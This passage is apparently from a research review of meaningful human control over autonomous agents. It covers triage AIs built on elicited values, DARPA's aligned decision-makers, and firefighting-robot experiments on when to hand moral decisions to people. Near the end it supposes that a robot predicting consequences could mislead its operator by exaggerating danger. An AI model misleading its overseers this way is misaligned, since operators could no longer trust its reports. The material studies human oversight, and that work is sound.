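The measure of moral control gave the most puzzling result. If a participant had said that married people should get priority, sending a married patient to intensive care scored +1, to a ward 0, and home −1. People who acted on their stated values should have averaged clearly above zero, but the averages ranged from −0.22 to 0.12 across the four conditions and overall did not differ significantly from zero.

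Van den Bosch and colleagues blame their questionnaire, because people who answer a few direct questions may not think deeply about what they value. They suggest using dialogue, or realistic situations that stir the emotions involved in such choices.

The scoring may be just as much to blame. The questions were about choosing between patients with equal medical needs, but the measure counted every decision, whatever the patient's symptoms. A participant who wanted to put married people first when beds were scarce got −1 for sending home a married woman with mild symptoms, even though that decision did not conflict with the preference. The result for supervised autonomy also suggests a scoring problem, because that agent had the participant's values built into its rule and still averaged −0.14. People who scored badly may therefore still hold the values they reported.

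Even so, the result is bad for agents built on elicited values. The experiment was meant to confirm that people's stated values carry over into their decisions, but it did not. A person can be held responsible for such an agent only if the values are really theirs. Before anyone relies on the agent, its designers should therefore show that a person's answers predict what that person would do in new cases. Without that evidence, blame for the agent's choices would rest only on how the person filled in a form.

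### Delegating triage to an aligned AI

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has taken almost the opposite approach, studying what would make people willing to hand over a decision instead of keeping a person involved in each one. Its In the Moment programme seeks algorithms that people trust to make decisions independently in situations such as battlefield triage, according to DARPA's *When should machines decide*. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, describes the goal as algorithms that share key attributes of trusted human decision-makers, with a numerical score for how closely they match.

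The programme's researchers first give people difficult cases and infer from their choices how much weight they give certain considerations. They then steer a language model towards the same weighting. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), the prompt describes an attribute, such as fairness or aversion to risk, and how a person high or low in it would act.

*ALIGN* (2025) gives an example in which a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief are both hurt, the thief more seriously. By default, the model treats the thief first because their injuries are worse. When set to give great weight to moral desert, it treats the other person first, citing their greater "moral merit". As in the TNO rule, a value can override medical need, but the language model can apply it to a case described in words rather than by a fixed list of patient features.

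A later method leaves less of the decision to the model. According to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, which develops these systems for DARPA, the model only rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and a formula selects the option closest to the person's profile. Suppose a medic scores 0.9 out of 1 on moral desert, and the model rates treating the thief at 0.1 and treating the other person at 0.8. The formula selects treating the other person, and anyone can check the ratings behind that choice.

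The evaluation team tested aligned systems with 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report results for four attributes: how far a medic favours patients who are not to blame for the situation, favours members of their own unit, protects their own safety, and searches for more casualties instead of treating those already found. Aligned systems matched people's profiles better than unaligned ones on all four. When participants had to delegate to one of the two, they chose the aligned system 85% of the time, which was the programme's target for its second phase, up from 60% in the first.

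This is a clear preference, but the choice was between two AIs, so it does not show that medics would rather delegate than decide for themselves. Alignment was also only weakly correlated with trust (about 0.2), so most of the variation in trust must come from something else.

More important for value elicitation, the profiles also predicted how people behaved in a more realistic triage exercise in virtual reality, including whom they treated first and whom they evacuated. The TNO experiment had not shown this link. McVay and colleagues do not say how strong it was, but it supports the suggestion that people reveal their values better through choices than through answers to direct questions.

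British military medics tried the same approach in October 2025. They reviewed decisions by a "medic" whose priorities were either like or unlike their own, and said whether they would delegate to it. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory in March 2026 before the results were ready, the participants learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. Concealing this isolates the effect of shared priorities, but people who trust a like-minded colleague may still refuse to trust an AI with the same priorities. People also could not fairly be held responsible for delegating to an AI that they thought was a person.

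These results partly supersede the 2020 paper's view that autonomous moral decision-making was impossible to implement effectively with the technology of the time. In simulated triage, an AI can now apply a profile of someone's priorities to new cases well enough that medics prefer it to an AI without one. According to Kitware, since April 2025 the programme has also worked on delegation with no person involved in the decision and has expanded into cybersecurity.

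But the 2020 paper set a higher standard for a full moral agent, which had to make a proper moral decision in any situation. In the Moment measures whether an AI decides as a particular person would, and that person may be wrong. An AI aligned with a medic who favours their own unit will favour it too, even though the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment.

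*Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* describes an AI system that gave emergency nurses triage advice and left the final decision to them. The Dutch health professionals preferred the same arrangement, and in both cases there is a risk that people will follow bad advice.

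## Military teams and firefighting robots, 2022–2026

In the triage simulations, one person worked with one agent and soon saw the results. Military operations are harder to keep under human control, because many people contribute to each decision, sometimes long before it has any effect. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that divides the path to an attack into 24 stages, starting with the political decision to go to war and ending with the attack. People make moral decisions throughout, each with different information, so it can be impossible to hold any one of them responsible for the outcome.

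### Control before and during an operation

Their 2023 chapter starts from three principles. Designers should aim for meaningful human control from the first analysis to the final tests. They should consider the people, the machines and the setting together, because a machine that is under control in one setting may not be in another. They should also expect several people to exercise control at different times. Prior control means deciding a moral question before it arises, and real-time control means deciding it as it arises.

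The chapter contains ten team design patterns, and its example of a surveillance drone shows how the main ones differ. The drone is searching an area at low altitude when civilians appear. Staying low makes the search more thorough, but climbing protects the civilians' privacy. As in the 2020 patterns, an operator can monitor the drone and decide then, or the drone can recognise the moral question or settle it itself. In other patterns, which use prior control, the operator decides before the flight that the drone may not fly low over civilians, and the drone follows this rule. Several people can share the prior decisions, or people can decide what they can in advance and make the final decision during the flight.

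An operator may fail to notice the civilians, and a rule may not suit the situation, for instance if a low pass is the only way to find a wounded person. Combining prior and real-time control guards against both problems but takes more of the operator's attention. Van Diggelen and colleagues also suggest that control up to the last moment may spare drone pilots some of the distress of killing from a distance. But such control could just as easily add to their distress, since participants in the triage experiment reported a lower moral load when the agent decided alone.

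Commanders can also restrict where a machine may act by itself. Goalkeeper, a naval system that shoots down missiles, fires autonomously only in open water, where falling debris does less harm, and only at fast incoming missiles, which are easy to identify. By the same logic, an army could allow armed land robots on open battlefields but ban them from cities, where they are more likely to meet civilians. This is prior control on a large scale, and it works only as long as conditions on the battlefield match what the planners expected.

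### Soldiers and a robot dog

Van Diggelen and colleagues tried their approach in an early-stage project for the Dutch Ministry of Defence. They imagined an unarmed, dog-shaped robot with the abilities they expected such robots to have in about eight years. In their scenario, an explosion hits a residential building in a fictional country, and nobody knows whether it was an accident or a terrorist attack. One team searches for victims while another secretly gathers information about possible attackers. Each team has three soldiers and five robots.

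Eight soldiers experienced the mission in virtual reality while walking on a treadmill. Several said control was important but should not add to their workload by making them approve many of the robot's actions. They also felt less in control when the robot was out of sight, because they did not know what it was doing.

A week later, the soldiers discussed the values at stake. They wanted robots to assist while people remained responsible, and they considered human judgement critical for triage. They expected trust in the robots to grow slowly and break easily: "trust comes on foot but goes on horseback". They also pointed out that a robot with its camera 70 cm above the ground could miss victims that a standing person would see, and that an enemy who spotted the robot would know soldiers were near.

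The soldiers wanted to know what the robot was doing without having to approve each step. In response, the researchers added requirements to show the robot's location and activities and to limit communication, and they suggested more prior control. The exercise helped find design problems, but it could not show which division of work would solve them because the researchers had not yet chosen a pattern.

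### Control that takes effect later

A known weakness of prior control is that people may not experience it as control. None of the health professionals in the triage study felt that their questionnaire gave them control. In the TU Delft master's thesis *Using explanations to improve subjective experience of control*, Zhang (2022) tested whether explanations would help. Neerincx was the responsible professor for the thesis.

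The 34 participants each led a simulated rescue after a disaster. Beforehand, they ranked five characteristics of victims, such as age and gender, and chose whom to favour on each. The robot compared victims on the highest-ranked characteristic and went on to the next only if that did not settle the choice. Half the participants also received explanations of which victim the robot would rescue, why, and what different ranking would have led it to rescue someone else.

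The explanations helped people predict what would happen. Those who received them answered 40% of the questions about future events correctly, against 26% in the other group. But the two groups felt about equally in control, with average ratings of 3.10 and 3.12 out of 5.

The study may have been too small to detect a difference. In Zhang's data, a rise of 10 percentage points in foresight went with a rise of 0.17 in the control rating. The explanations raised foresight by 14 points, which at that rate would predict a gain of only about 0.24. Individual ratings varied by two or three times that much, so a gain that small could easily go undetected with 17 people per group.

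Zhang suggests two other reasons. Some participants missed parts of the explanations under time pressure, much as the triage professionals had ignored theirs. Participants also could not act on what they learned, because they could not overrule the robot or change their ranking once the rescue began. Six complained that they had too small a role in the task. Explanations may help people foresee a bad decision, but are unlikely to give them control unless they can also intervene.

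### Measuring control

The triage studies had shown that feelings are an unreliable measure of control. Ruben Verhagen, a doctoral researcher at TU Delft supervised by Neerincx and Myrthe Tielman, looked for better measures. In 2024 Verhagen and colleagues held a focus group with five experts about a firefighting robot. The Rotterdam fire brigade already sends a remote-controlled robot into buildings that are too dangerous for people. The experts discussed a more autonomous version that would use dynamic task allocation and let an operator take back any decision.

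Verhagen and colleagues identified tracing, the condition that someone must understand the robot and its effects, as the most quantifiable part of meaningful human control. Researchers could, for example, test what the operator knows about the situation. Good results can help confirm that a person had control, but how much control depends on the reasons behind the results. An operator who leaves a decision to the robot after thinking about it has more control than one who never noticed there was one to make. Verhagen and colleagues therefore proposed combining tests and questionnaires with interviews after a simulation.

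They also proposed classifying what operators do when the robot keeps a decision. If the decision is morally sensitive, taking it back is a hit and leaving it with the robot is a miss. Taking back a decision that is not sensitive is a false alarm, which they consider less serious. To use this classification, researchers must know which decisions really are sensitive.

### Scoring a rescue decision

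For an experiment published in 2025, Verhagen and colleagues built a robot that itself estimated how morally sensitive a situation was. Firefighters from Rotterdam identified the features that matter in four kinds of decision. The researchers then asked 54 people to rate how morally sensitive various situations were, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (extremely), and fitted a formula to the ratings for each kind of decision.

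One of the decisions is whether to send in firefighters to rescue a critically injured victim. Its moral sensitivity, M, starts at 6.47 and falls by 0.050 for every minute left before the building could collapse. It falls by another 1.91 if the temperature is below the safety threshold, and by 0.48 if the victim is close to the source of the fire. Suppose the building is too hot, the victim is far from the source, and 40 minutes remain:

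M = 6.47 − 0.050 × 40 = 4.47

Each participant worked with two versions of the agent. The less autonomous one passed on any decision that scored above 3.5, and the more autonomous one only those above 5.0. For a victim far from the source, the formula gives these results:

| Time left | Temperature | Score | Less autonomous agent | More autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | Below threshold | 1.56 | Agent decides | Agent decides |
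| 40 minutes | Too high | 4.47 | Person decides | Agent decides |
| 20 minutes | Too high | 5.47 | Person decides | Person decides |

The 54 raters had also said how comfortable they would be with the robot making each decision. Their average comfort turned negative at a score of 4.2, so Verhagen and colleagues treated this as the appropriate point for handing over the decision and set their two thresholds on either side of it. If the building is too hot and the victim is far from the source, the score passes 4.2 when about 45 minutes remain, but the more autonomous agent keeps the decision until about 29 minutes remain.

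The researchers acknowledge that 4.2 is subjective, since nobody can establish objectively when a person should decide. It is also an average, so an operator who finds a decision more sensitive than the raters did would have to notice that the agent was keeping it, and would still have to answer for the result. The evidence for the effect of time is also fairly thin. Both rescue situations in the survey gave the building 30 minutes, so this part of the formula must come from the changes that respondents said would alter their rating.

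### The firefighting experiment

The 72 participants each supervised the robot in two simulated fires of up to 15 minutes, one with each version of the agent. The robot searched 14 offices for victims and fires. At each decision, the agent described the situation and the options, gave its sensitivity score and announced who would decide. One group received only this information. Another also saw how much each feature had added to the score, and a third saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option.

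The less autonomous agent passed 71% of decisions to the participant, and the more autonomous one passed 19%. Participants had more moral trust in the less autonomous agent (5.81 against 5.44 out of 7), meaning they considered it more ethical and sincere. They also agreed more with how it divided the decisions, and overrode it less. They trusted the competence of both agents about equally. The explanations had no significant effect on either kind of trust.

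Verhagen and colleagues measured meaningful human control by scoring five things: how well participants felt they could exercise control, what they knew about the situation, how well they understood the agent, whether they intervened at the right times, and their sense of moral responsibility. They used each participant's lowest score as the overall score for control, reasoning that a person who feels responsible but does not understand the agent is not really in control, however high the other scores are. Average control was 50.6% with the less autonomous agent and 46.9% with the more autonomous one, a statistically significant difference. Explanations again made no significant difference.

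This gap of less than four points is hard to interpret. The score for understanding the agent was most often the lowest (39% of cases). It was based partly on questions such as which victim the robot had found in office 9, so an operator could know exactly when the agent kept decisions for itself and still score badly by forgetting where the victims were.

The score for interventions also favoured the less autonomous agent. With that agent, participants could get full marks by leaving every allocation alone, but with the more autonomous one they had to take back each decision that scored between 4.2 and 5.0. Interventions were the weakest link in 19% of cases with the more autonomous agent and 1% with the less autonomous one. Some of the difference in control therefore comes from how the researchers defined control. They argue that changing the 4.2 threshold would hardly affect their results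 because they used it only for this score, but the threshold may have a larger effect on the comparison of control.

Most importantly, participants working with the more autonomous agent took back only 27% of the decisions between 4.2 and 5.0. In the terms of the 2024 study, they missed nearly three quarters of the decisions they should have made. Some of these misses may have been deliberate, since participants who did not intervene often said they trusted the agent and found it competent. Even so, the result is a warning about any pattern in which a person watches a machine and is supposed to step in, such as the one with the drone operator. If designers set the threshold too high, the operator probably will not correct the error.

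### Explaining the consequences

Participants who saw the possible consequences took back more decisions than the other two groups. With the more autonomous agent, the difference grew once the score passed 4.1, so these participants did respond to moral sensitivity. In interviews, some of them said they took decisions back because such decisions should remain under human control. Nobody in the group without additional information gave that reason.

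The effect was small, however, with an association of 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1 between the type of explanation and what people did. Taking on more decisions also brought more pressure. In the group that saw consequences, the feeling of exercising control was the weakest element of control in 24% of cases, against about 16% in the other groups. This may be why better interventions did not raise the overall control score.

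The researchers also wrote the consequences by hand, knowing how the simulation worked. A real robot would have to predict the consequences in a burning building, and it could mislead the operator if it exaggerated the danger to firefighters.

### Do people prefer more involvement?

Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer being more involved to giving the agent more autonomy. The direct evidence for this is weak. Only 38 of the 72 participants (53%) noticed the difference between the agents, although one handed over almost four times as many decisions as the other. Of these 38, 22 preferred the less autonomous agent (58% of those who noticed, but less than a third of all participants), 11 preferred the more autonomous one, and 5 had no preference.

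The results on moral trust and agreement are better evidence, because they come from all participants. But the more autonomous agent was designed to keep decisions that raters did not want a robot to make. Participants may have objected to this without wanting more involvement in general. The researchers suspect that people would not like an agent that left nearly everything to them, and the soldiers in the military study had said much the same about approving the robot's actions.

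The participants were also an unusual group, recruited from the researchers' university and personal contacts. Of the 72 participants, 68 were under 35 and 67 had at least a bachelor's degree. Most rescued every victim with either agent, so they rarely faced a bad outcome. Firefighters, who know the work and may have to explain a death afterwards, could want either more control or more help.

### A robot that suggests where to go

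Verhagen's doctoral dissertation, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (2026), brings these studies together and adds one with a physical robot. Fire brigades still steer such robots by remote control, as the brigade in Limburg-Noord did when it first used its robot, at a large shop fire in May 2025. Steering them is difficult when smoke blocks the cameras. Verhagen's system instead proposes three destinations and explains them. The operator chooses one and identifies doors, victims and obstacles, while the robot drives.

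Four people without firefighting experience tried both remote control and the new system. With the new system they typically crashed less (a median of 0.5 crashes instead of 3), but they explored 37.5% of the rooms instead of 87.5% and found a third of the victims instead of three quarters. They still appreciated the new system because they found steering frustrating. Another 26 people, who only watched videos, preferred remote control and thought the new system would be harder work. A firefighting expert who watched the same videos saw the new system as an improvement, but wanted to be able to take full manual control at times.

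Verhagen concludes that showing videos to non-experts is a poor way to evaluate teamwork between people and robots. That may be true, but four users and one expert are too few to settle it. The number of victims found, which does not depend on who evaluates the system, also counts against the new system, although more training might help. The study does not show how to divide moral decisions, because the task was to explore rooms and find victims.

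An earlier experiment in the dissertation offers a reason to involve people that does not depend on their preferences. In a simulated search and rescue task with 80 participants, the agent broke people's trust. Trust seemed to match the agent's actual reliability more closely in teams where people and agent acted jointly, which Verhagen describes as a first indication. If the finding also holds for moral decisions, working with the agent would help people judge when to rely on it.

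One of the dissertation's main conclusions is that responsible teamwork requires agents to explain the potential consequences of decisions. This is a stronger claim than the 2025 experiment supports. The experiment showed that such explanations lead people to take back somewhat more decisions, but not that teams without them act irresponsibly.

Verhagen's case against full moral agents also departs from the 2025 paper's point about accountability. In the dissertation, Verhagen acknowledges the argument that even a fully autonomous moral agent could be under meaningful human control if it met the conditions of tracking and tracing. Verhagen still considers such an agent undesirable and would rather have people make the moral decisions with explanations from the agent. On this view, robots should become more autonomous only as far as transparency and explanations can keep the work responsible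 and under human control. Since no explanation in the 2025 experiment significantly raised the measure of control, that limit may leave little room for more autonomy at present.
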